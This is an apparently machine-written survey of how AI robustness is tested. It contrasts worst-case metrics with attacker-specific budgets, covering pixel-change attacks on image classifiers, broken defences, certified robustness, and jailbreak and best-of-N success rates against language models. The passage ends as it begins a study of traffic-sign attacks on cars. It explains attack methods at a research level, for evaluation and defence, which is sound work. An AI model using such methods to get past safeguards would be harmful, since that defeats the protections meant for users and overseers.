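# Testing AI robustness: specific attacker scenarios or general worst-case metrics

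## Two ways to test robustness, and what it means for a test to predict failure

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly when its inputs are unusual or when someone is trying to make it fail. Testers usually measure it by attacking the system before anyone else does, but they disagree about which attacks to try. Some look for the worst result any attacker could cause within a broad limit on inputs. Others describe one attacker, with a purpose and a budget, and measure what that attacker could achieve. The two approaches can rank the same two systems in opposite order, so it matters which one better predicts failures after release.

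Much of the research grew out of work on image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to a category. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model make a mistake. The best-known ones are photographs that a classifier puts in the wrong category because of changes too faint for a person to notice.

Developers of language models add safeguards, which are measures intended to stop misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or running a separate classifier that blocks them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works across a wide range of harmful requests, though each tester decides how wide the range must be. How much a jailbreak matters depends on the capability gain, which is what an attacker can do with the jailbroken model that existing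 tools would not already allow. This gain may be very small. Prompt injection is a related attack in which instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, make it act against its own user.

### Threat models

A threat model is the set of assumptions a test makes about the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. The goal might be to cause any error, or a particular one, such as getting a malicious program labelled harmless. Testers distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about the model's internals, from black-box attackers, who see only its inputs and outputs. Access is what the attacker can manipulate, such as the pixels of an image file or only a physical object in front of a camera. Resources, also called the attacker budget, are the queries, computing, money, time or skill the attacker may use.

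*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, argues that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. It also insists on adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the particular defence or to the target's responses. It argues that a static attack, which is fixed before the test, provides very little evidence because a defence can stop it by accident.

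### The two measures

A general worst-case evaluation reports the most damage possible within a broad limit on inputs. Its usual form is an expected loss under the worst allowed change to each input:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x)}L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here f is the model, x is an ordinary input (such as a photograph of a cat) and y is its correct label. Testers draw these pairs from the distribution 𝒟, and 𝔼 is the average over them. S(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the attacker may submit, and x′ is one of them. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer f(x′) gets worse. To compute R, testers find the most damaging permitted change to each test input, record the resulting loss and average the losses. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R is the share of inputs for which an attacker could cause a wrong answer.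 In the pixel-change benchmarks for image classifiers, S(x) typically contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε.

Despite its name, this metric is an average of many local worst cases. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that it gives no guarantee about the worst input the system could receive.

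A threat-model-specific evaluation tests what one described attacker with limited resources can achieve against the system as deployed. The corresponding quantity is the chance that an attacker with budget B reaches goal G:

$$P(B,G)=\max_{a\in A,\;\mathrm{cost}(a)\le B}\Pr\left[a\text{ achieves }G\text{ against the deployed system}\right]$$

A is the set of attack plans available given this attacker's knowledge and access, a is one such plan, and cost(a) is the resources it requires. The deployed system includes the model and whatever surrounds it, such as filters, query limits, account bans and human reviewers. The formula can also be used in reverse, by fixing a probability, such as one half, and finding the smallest budget that reaches it.

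*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) does both for language models, with computing as the budget. Security engineers have long called the effort needed to breach a system its work factor, and the paper applies this idea to jailbreaks. Its example uses the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts (or of attacker goals) that succeed under a test's rules. Two models are asked for a defamatory article. One writes it at once, and the other refuses nine times and gives in on the tenth. If the test allows ten queries, both score 100%, and the result doesn't show the tenfold difference in effort.

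The two measures differ in degree, in how tightly they restrict the attacker and how much of the surrounding system they count. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), who built their training method around the general formula in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write that the set of allowed changes "formalizes the manipulative power of the adversary". This makes the formula a threat model, in which the attacker seeks any increase in the loss, can write directly to the input and, because the formula takes a true maximum, has complete knowledge and unlimited time. Mądry and colleagues then relax this model. They conjecture that their networks resist any attacker who relies on gradients (the slopes that show which small changes raise the loss fastest), and they compare this restriction with cryptography, where designers assume an adversary with bounded computing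 power. The budgeted formula also contains a maximum, since it takes the worst case over all attacks within the attacker's budget.

The general version is hard to apply to language models, and *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Researchers testing image classifiers had a reason to keep x′ close to x, because replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an attack. But a language model's harmful answer is harmful whatever prompt produced it, and researchers have not agreed on a bound for prompts. If S contains every possible text, most models fail somewhere in it, so the worst case no longer distinguishes between them. Testers therefore measure the attack success rate after a set number of tries, or the cost of an attack, instead. For example, the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many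 dollars an attacker would spend before finding a universal jailbreak.

### The case for each

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for testing robustness, and the right method depends on the reason. First, a developer may expect somebody to attack the system, in which case the test should imitate that attacker. Second, a developer may worry that the system will fail by chance. If it fails once in a billion times, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search may find it directly. If a powerful adversary searches and finds nothing, an accident is unlikely to trigger a failure either. Third, a scientist may want to know how far machine perception still is from human perception, since invisible noise does not make people mistake a cat for something else. The second and third reasons do not require a real attacker, so the general metric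 is the natural choice for both.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) defend the metric as something a tester can at least approximate. A builder of high-stakes systems would like to know the highest loss over all inputs that could ever occur, but computing it would require searching the whole input space and knowing the right answer everywhere in it. Searching only near known examples solves both problems, because ordinary optimisation methods work there and the correct label does not change if ε is small enough. They call the result adversarial risk and treat it as a stand-in for the true worst case.

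However, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so testers estimate it by running a particular attack and reporting the damage. A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, so the reported risk can only be too low. The gap between the reported and true risk, which Uesato and colleagues call "obscurity", can be very large. One image-cleaning defence that had won a competition kept 75% accuracy against adversarial images that testers had made using the undefended model. When Uesato and colleagues ran a standard attack on the whole defended system, accuracy fell to zero.

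Gilmer and colleagues object to the rules. They surveyed dozens of papers that proposed defences against small changes to images, many of them in the name of security, and asked which real attackers would be bound by those rules. They propose that researchers state the attacker's goal and knowledge, the actions open to them, who moves first and whether the game repeats. The available actions matter most. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get it past a copyright detector, but can crop the video or add a thick border because viewers want to see the match and will tolerate the changes. Someone disguising their face needs only to look like an ordinary person and has no original to stay close to. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing real case in which the attacker's change had to be imperceptible. The case that papers cited most often was a doctored stop sign, but an attacker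 could knock the sign over instead, and Gilmer and colleagues include a photograph of one that had been knocked over.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested attacks that ignored the limit on pixel changes. Their target was the defence by Mądry and colleagues, then the best pixel-change defence for handwritten digits. When they altered only the background of each image, leaving the digit perfectly readable, the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at random, with no knowledge of the model, produced an error after a median of six queries. They also describe a cruder "test set attack", which is to submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Several of the defences they reviewed made this attack easier by making ordinary errors more common.

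Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this. In his view, the number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can easily find and repeat them, as is the case with errors from small computed changes. He would settle the trade-off by estimating how often attackers are present. The paper reproduces one such comparison, in which a hardened classifier was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. Goodfellow's defense of the worst-case metric therefore depends on how often real attackers are present.

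Evidence from deployed products supports Gilmer and colleagues on the main point. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes what a Microsoft team learned by attacking, with full access, machine learning systems that had millions of users. Unsophisticated attacks were more likely than computed pixel changes and just as hard to stop, and most relevant attackers had no way to make tiny changes to the model's input. These findings are in tension with a claim by Carlini and colleagues, who concede that the pixel-limited threat model is "highly limited" but hold that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. Both may be right, because the fragile model may fail under a different attack. The benchmark would then correctly predict failure without showing which attack would cause it or what resources that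 attack would take.

A worst-case score is an upper limit on damage only if the tester found the true maximum and real attackers stay inside S. Uesato and colleagues undermine the first assumption, and Gilmer and colleagues undermine the second. Results from testing a specific attacker scenario are also only as good as the tester's guess about the attacker, which can become outdated as attackers change.

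### Two invented systems

Two hypothetical systems show how much the choice of test matters. Each attack on System A has an independent 5% chance of success. System B resists every attack until an attacker has spent $14,000 finding one particular weakness, which then works every time.

The chance that n attempts on A all fail is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. If an attempt costs $1, an attacker with $100 will almost certainly break A but cannot break B. If the operator of A closes accounts quickly, so that each attempt costs $1,000 in new accounts and labour, an attacker with $14,000 can make 14 attempts on A, with a 51.2% chance that at least one succeeds. The same attacker could spend the $14,000 on B instead and be certain to break it.

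| What the tester measures | System A | System B | Weaker system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single free attempt | 5% | 0% | A |
| Success with $100, at $1 per attempt | 99.4% | 0% | A |
| Success with $13,000, at $1,000 per attempt | 48.7% | 0% | A |
| Success with $14,000, at $1,000 per attempt | 51.2% | 100% | B |
| Whether any attack at all can work | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Cost of 1,000 successes, at $1 per attempt | about $20,000 | $14,000 | B |

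The last row assumes that B's weakness costs nothing to reuse. Each success against A takes 20 attempts on average, so at $1 per attempt it costs about $20. B is therefore the cheaper target for an attacker who wants more than 700 successes, and it becomes the cheaper target for everyone as soon as someone publishes the weakness.

The 99.4% figure also assumes that attempts are independent. Real requests differ in how well a model resists them. In the extreme case, A's 5% could mean that one request in twenty always works and the other nineteen never do, so a hundred attempts would succeed on no more requests than one attempt. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over probabilities with two shape parameters, α and β. With α = 0.1 and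 β = 1.9, values inside the range they commonly observed, the average success rate on one attempt is still 5%, but by their formula a hundred attempts succeed on only about a third of requests. They also found that the ranking of attack methods can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, a method that makes superficial random edits to a prompt did worse than another method on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

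### What a test can predict

A test can predict which system will fail first, how often or at what cost a system will fail, or what kind of failure will occur. A test that predicts one of these may not predict the others.

To predict which system will fail first, a test only has to rank the systems correctly. It can do this with unrealistic attacks, as long as the weaknesses it finds correlate with the ones attackers use. But the scores must be comparable, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that attack success rates often are not. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) adds that a powerful attack may be useless for distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones. If it breaks both kinds 90% of the time, the tester can't tell from the result which kind they have.

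Rates and costs ask more of a test, because the numbers themselves have to carry over to deployment. Scale alone makes that difficult: Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models answer billions a day. If query i produces a bad output with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one bad output in n queries is

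$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

which is the calculation for system A with a different probability for each attempt. Jones and colleagues estimate these probabilities on a small set, look at how the largest ones grow as the set grows, and extrapolate. Using 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of their misuse forecasts. That is respectable, but the later queries came from the same source as the test queries, and the simulated attackers did not adapt.

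A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety when the failures in question are rarer. Kaur gives the example of a test of 520 prompts with no failures. That result raises the odds that a model fails on 0.5% of prompts rather than 1% by a factor of almost 14, but it raises the odds that the model fails on one prompt in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000 by a factor of only about 1.3.

Predicting the kind of failure means specifying the type of input, the component that fails, and how the attacker uses the failure. Narrow tests are weakest at this. In the products that Evtimov and colleagues examined, vulnerabilities often arose from the way ordinary program code combined the outputs of several models, and no test of a single model would have found them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes more broadly that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system might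 later fail.

### Why the record is hard to check against

Checking any of these predictions requires comparing them with deployment failures, meaning breaches, bypasses or misuses of a system after its release, whether by criminals or by outside researchers. The known failures are a poor sample because researchers publish their methods, while attackers have good reason to keep theirs secret and companies that notice an attack may also keep quiet. The public record therefore probably overrepresents the techniques that researchers favour, which makes tests built on those techniques look better than they are at predicting what kind of failure occurs.

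Failure rates are hard to estimate because outsiders may learn of a successful attack but seldom learn how many attempts failed before it or what they cost. Without that information, a system that fails against 5% of attacks and one that fails against 0.05% can look the same to them. The order in which systems fail depends on how much attention each one attracts, so a widely used system may fail before a weaker one that nobody attacks.

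Repairs make it even harder to check whether a test predicted failure. As Rando and colleagues observe, companies update closed models without announcing it, so outsiders often cannot tell which version a result describes or whether the flaw is still there. A useful test also tends to prevent the failures that would confirm it was accurate. If testers find the $14,000 weakness in system B and the developer removes it before release, no attacker exploits it, and the public record looks the same as if the weakness had never existed.

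## Image classifiers and small pixel changes

Using the general worst-case formula as a test requires deciding which changes S(x) contains. For image classifiers, this usually means choosing ε, the most that any pixel may change. The most common test images come from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories such as frogs and trucks.

### The limit on changes

A computer stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, that run from 0 to 255. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which means the attacker may raise or lower each number by up to 8, or about 3% of its range. One image contains 3,072 of these numbers. If δ = x′ − x is the list of changes, with the range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, researchers measure its size with a norm:

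$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one number, so the rule above is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Some researchers also use ℓ0, which counts how many numbers changed.

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms allow different attacks. A common ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255, which the ℓ∞ limit allows, produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. But an attacker under the ℓ2 limit could change a single value by 0.5, half its range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Neither set of permitted images contains the other, so a defence against one attacker may not stop the other.

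### Projected gradient descent

Even if each number could only go up by 8 or down by 8, there would be 2³⁰⁷² altered versions of a single image, far too many to try. An attacker with full access to the model can follow the gradient instead. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, set out as a repeated update. For the ℓ∞ limit it is

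$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_{S(x)}\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t}L(f(x_t),y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack starts from a random image within the limit. At each step, it computes whether raising or lowering each number in the image would increase the loss, and moves that number by a small amount α in that direction. Proj then moves any number that has gone past the limit back to it. Suppose a number is 100 in the original image and must stay between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 103, α is 2, and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the number goes to 105, 107 and then 109, which Proj cuts to 108. A typical attack takes hundreds or thousands of steps.

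Developers also use this attack to train models. In adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues built around the attack, the developer uses it to alter the training images and trains the model to label the altered versions correctly. The highest-scoring models all build on this idea.

Projected gradient descent may find no error only because the search got stuck, and researchers have often mistaken such failed searches for evidence of robustness.

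### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

The result of a search depends on its step size and loss function, and researchers testing their own defences used to choose both. Croce and Hein removed most of that freedom in 2020 with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) lists the four attacks. APGD-CE and APGD-DLR are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. APGD-CE uses the ordinary training loss, while APGD-DLR uses a loss based on differences between the model's scores for the categories. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Square Attack uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients, so it can succeed where a misleading gradient stops the others.

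An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model labels the original correctly and all four attacks fail. Talluri reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 models this way. In all but one case, they obtained lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Its organisers restrict the kinds of model they admit, and they invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks designed for particular models. The ranking uses the "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure that anyone has established. These are some of its CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255:

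| Rank | Model | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large adversarially trained network (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same network with an added filtering step, MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 16 | Network with a "neural ODE" component (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| 79 | Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
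| 99 | Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The top CIFAR-10 model was still in first place when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the rankings in June 2026. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which measured how robustness grows with the size of the model and of its training set. They added 300 million synthetic images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, the best model on RobustBench reaches only 42.66% robust accuracy.

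The last two columns of the table show how far an automatic test can be trusted. The neural ODE model would rank fifth on AutoAttack alone, but adversarial images made using a related model pushed it down to sixteenth. MeanSparse would rank first on AutoAttack alone. But for 94 of the 98 defended models, the figures in the two columns are within half a point of each other. This agreement is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks, because many of those models may never have been tested with an attack designed specifically for them.

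### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust models make more mistakes than undefended ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from the leaderboard with undefended ones and found that the accuracy gap depends heavily on which undefended models are used. The 98 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255 averaged 12.0 percentage points below the best undefended classifier, which scores 99.5%, but 7.6 points below undefended models of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100, the two gaps were 29.5 and 17.5 points. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories and a usual limit of 4/255, they were 17.9 and 8.5 points.

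The second comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of robust training. It is still approximate, because Bunzel had to substitute a related design for about half the models. Someone choosing a product may care more about the first comparison, since they can pick an undefended model of any design.

The best robust model on CIFAR-10 gets 6.32% of ordinary test images wrong, compared with 0.5% for the best undefended classifier. Gilmer and colleagues described a crude attack in which someone submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. An attacker drawing at random from the test set would need about 16 images on average against the robust model and about 200 against the undefended one. The robust model is therefore easier to attack this way, despite its far higher robust accuracy.

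### False defences

A defence can make gradient-based attacks fail by making the gradient useless, without removing any adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose designers claimed robustness against attackers with full access but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on useless gradients of this kind, which the paper calls obfuscated gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits on attackers that each defence's designers had chosen.

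Some of the defences used operations that have no useful gradient. "Thermometer encoding" replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer, so the model's output changes in jumps. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone achieved about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model less accurate.

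Other defences added randomness, so a gradient computed from one random draw was misleading for the next. One such defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a more thorough one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many draws and reduced accuracy to zero. A third group of defences ran so many computations in sequence that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. The accuracy of one of these, which used an image generator to clean each picture, fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

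Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms that should make a tester suspicious. A one-step attack should not beat one that takes many steps, and an attacker with no knowledge of the model should not beat one with full knowledge. With no limit on changes, every attack should eventually succeed, since the attacker could replace the whole picture. The published results for thermometer encoding already showed one of these symptoms, because adversarial images made on a different model reduced the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access reduced it only to 80%.

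Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke every one, although almost all had been tested with adaptive attacks. Most of the defences added no robustness. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those the designers had tried. The designers had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

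One of the thirteen, "k-winners-take-all", keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network, so tiny changes to an image make the output jump. On RobustBench it scores 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% under a longer version of two of AutoAttack's attacks. An attack designed for the defence cut the score of a different network that used it to 0.16%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing, which is why the leaderboard needs tests by outsiders as well as AutoAttack.

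Some recent defences add noise to an image, then use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to remove both the noise and any adversarial change. According to Talluri, these defences also failed in 2025 when Kassis and colleagues computed the gradients correctly and took enough random samples.

This history explains why researchers in the field distrust limits on the attacker's computing budget. Athalye and colleagues argue that artificial limits are not meaningful, because a model that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Their argument is convincing when an attack takes seconds and a better algorithm could soon remove the difference, but less so when the attacker spends money or loses an account with each attempt. Ehghaghi and colleagues had the latter situation in mind when they measured the effort needed to jailbreak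 a model.

### Testing the attacks

A tester can also get a false result from a good attack that is badly coded. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from public software libraries and from the attacks' inventors. It tested them against nine models and limited each attack to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which compute an answer, and backward passes, which compute a gradient.

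For each attack they plotted the model's accuracy against the permitted size of change ε. A better attack makes the curve fall sooner and leaves less area beneath it. They also constructed a best attack by taking, for every image, the smallest successful change that any of the attacks had found. The score of attack a is then

$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_*}$$

where ρ is the model's ordinary accuracy, ε₀ is the size of change at which the best attack defeats the model on every image, and A_a and A_* are the areas under the two curves. An attack that always matches the best one scores 1, or 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0.

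The same attack could score very differently depending on where the code came from. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm, the inventors' version of APGD scored 97.5% and the version in the ART library scored 77.5%. Under ℓ1 the gap was wider, at about 91% against 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced this to ART's default of restarting the search five times instead of once, which used up its budget before it had tried smaller changes. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, however, the inventors' version scored 39.1%, while a version in another library, which used a different loss function by default, scored 97%.

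They also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash. A developer who happened to pick the weaker code could report a higher robustness score without changing the model. No attack reached 100%, so even a well-implemented one misses some adversarial examples that others could find, which supports AutoAttack's approach of combining several attacks.

### What a certificate proves

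Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a certificate, which is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer for a particular image, even a change found by an attack invented later.

One way to prove that an image classifier is robust to small pixel changes is to calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that each part of the network could take for any permitted input. If the lowest possible score for the correct category is higher than the highest possible score for every other category, no permitted change can cause an error. The ranges tend to widen at each layer, so the method often fails to prove that a model is robust even when it is.

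Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues established in 2019, works for larger networks. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Changing the original slightly moves this cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the two clouds overlap and the vote cannot change much. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p, which must be above one half, the answer stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 size below

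$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. The system has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee carries a small, stated chance of being wrong.

One model on RobustBench has been proven robust on 32.24% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy must lie between those figures, which are less than half a percentage point apart. The top model's 73.71% is only an upper limit, which a better attack could lower. But the proven model labels just 44.73% of ordinary images correctly, so few people would want to use it.

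A certificate also doesn't cover larger changes, a different norm, photographs unlike those in the test, or the camera and software around the model. The model's answer may be stable but wrong, so provable accuracy counts only images that the model labels correctly. The proof depends on the program that checks it, and Talluri cites work by He and colleagues that found bugs in three established verification programs.

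### Changes outside the limit

Carlini and colleagues expect a model that fails the pixel-change test to fail under realistic attacks too. However, most of the evidence suggests that a model with a high score for small pixel changes often does not cope better with other changes.

Athalye and colleagues, who could not break Mądry and colleagues' defence within its stated limit, noted that training only on ℓ∞ attacks gives limited protection under other measures of distance. Talluri describes a larger comparison, MultiRobustBench, in which Dai and colleagues ran nine types of attack at 20 strengths against 16 models. Under the most damaging attack for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing, even for models whose average across attacks had improved. This result depends on the maximum strength tested, since any classifier fails if the changes are large enough. Talluri also reports that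 new types of attack can reverse the order of the models, which is a more serious problem for a leaderboard.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers with changes that the models' developers had not trained against, such as artificial fog and snow whose patterns the attacker could optimise. Existing defences gave little protection, and the researchers concluded that ℓ∞ scores give a narrow picture of robustness. Kaufmann and colleagues later added many more attacks to the collection and found training methods that helped against unfamiliar ones.

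In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested a large collection of ImageNet models on natural changes, which involve no attacker, using newly gathered photographs and video frames. Better classifiers tend to do better on any set of photographs, so the researchers checked whether each model did better on the new images than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Models that were robust to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often had little or no advantage on the natural ones. Training on larger and more varied collections of images was the main thing that helped, but it closed only part of the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the new images.

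This weakens the argument that a search by a powerful adversary also protects against accidents. The argument still holds for accidents inside the set the adversary searched, such as faint sensor noise. An unusual camera angle changes thousands of pixels by much more than the limit of 8, so finding no errors within that limit gives no assurance about it.

### When the attacker chooses the measure last

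Better training might close these gaps in practice, but *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) proved that it cannot do so for every task. The researchers observe that nobody has a single formula for the changes people fail to notice, since a person may overlook a small rotation as easily as a few altered pixels. They therefore studied a defender who must train the model before learning which measure of change will limit the attacker.

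Every example in the constructed task belongs to class 0 or class 1. In a simplified version, an example consists of three copies of its class label, each encrypted with a different key, and a classifier can read a copy only if it has stored the matching key. The keys are so large that a small model can store only one. Under the measure of change, any alteration to two of the copies exceeds the attacker's limit, so the attacker can alter only the third.

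If the defender knows the measure in advance, the small model only needs to store the key to a protected copy and read the class from it. If the attacker chooses the measure after training, the small model fails, because the attacker can find out which copy it reads, pick a measure that leaves that copy unprotected, and replace it with an encrypted copy of the opposite class. A model large enough to store all three keys is safe under any of the measures, because it can read every copy and take a majority vote.

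The full theorem extends this to n features. Under mild cryptographic assumptions, a model of size ℓ can be robust if its designer knows the measure during training, and a model of size n·ℓ can be robust for every measure in the family. But an efficient attacker who chooses the measure after training can fool any efficient classifier smaller than about half of n·ℓ. Preparing for every measure in effect requires storing the training data instead of learning something compact from it.

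Döttling and colleagues designed the task to have this property, and their proof does not show that photographs share it. It does show that robustness under one norm, however well chosen, does not always bring robustness under the others. The result is also a problem for people who prefer to test specific attackers, because a compact model built to stop one described attacker may not withstand another whose options nobody foresaw.

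### What the test is good for

Defenders of the pixel-change test can accept all of this and still want to keep it. The claim that a model resists every change up to 8/255 is precise, and one counterexample refutes it. Without such a test, the defences that Athalye's and Tramèr's teams broke might still look sound. Images made on another model were enough to cut the accuracy of one of these defences, thermometer encoding, so exposing it did not require full access.

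Robust accuracy depends only on whether a harmful change exists, so a defence that removed 99% of harmful changes around every image would score 0%, the same as no defence. Olivier and Raj (2023) raised this possibility in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* and tested it. For ℓ∞ attacks, they fixed a random pattern of changes to the whole image and let the attacker alter only some of the numbers in it. The more numbers the attacker needed to control before finding an error, the rarer the harmful changes must be. Most of the "broken" defences they tested had not reduced the number of harmful changes at all, so their low scores were accurate.

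The test also lets researchers measure progress toward closing the gap between machine and human vision, whether or not any criminal uses the attack. The best score on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' method to almost 74%. Croce and Hein's fixed attacks make weak testing an unlikely explanation for the rise, but that increase may still overstate how much the models have changed. Olivier and Raj found that many improvements came from removing the last few harmful changes around images that were already almost safe. They also found that training on more varied versions of the images made harmful changes rarer without raising robust accuracy.

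This test has been shown to support only one of the three kinds of prediction, which system is weaker, and only for attackers who stay within the same limit. Even within that limit, a tailored attack can move a model eleven places in the ranking. Beyond it, the ranking can reverse. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, concludes from a survey of attacks and defences in computer vision that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of real-world performance under attack.

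The scores don't predict how often a deployed system will fail or how much effort an attack will take. The top model's 26.29% failure rate is the share of test images that it gets wrong either before or after an attack, regardless of how long each successful attack took. Testers also can't use the test to learn what kind of failure to expect, because they chose which kind to test for when they set the limit on pixel changes.

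## Traffic sign recognition in cars on the road

Many new cars have a camera behind the windscreen that reads road signs and shows them on the dashboard. Some cars also use the reading to set their speed. Since 2017, researchers have attacked these systems with printed stickers and posters. An attacker of this kind can change what stands beside the road but can't edit the camera's picture, so the pixel limits used to test image classifiers don't describe what the attacker can do. A hiding attack alters a real sign so that the system fails to detect it. An appearing attack puts up an object that the system mistakes for a sign.

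Nearly all published success rates came from tests on public recognition models, not on cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the published hiding attacks on commercially available cars.

### Four cars on a rooftop

The team borrowed or rented four models from popular US brands, all from 2023 or 2024. The team calls the cars C1 to C4 under an agreement with the manufacturers, and reveals only that they are among five named models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry. C1 reads only stop signs, C3 and C4 read only speed limits, and C2 reads both, giving five combinations of car and sign type.

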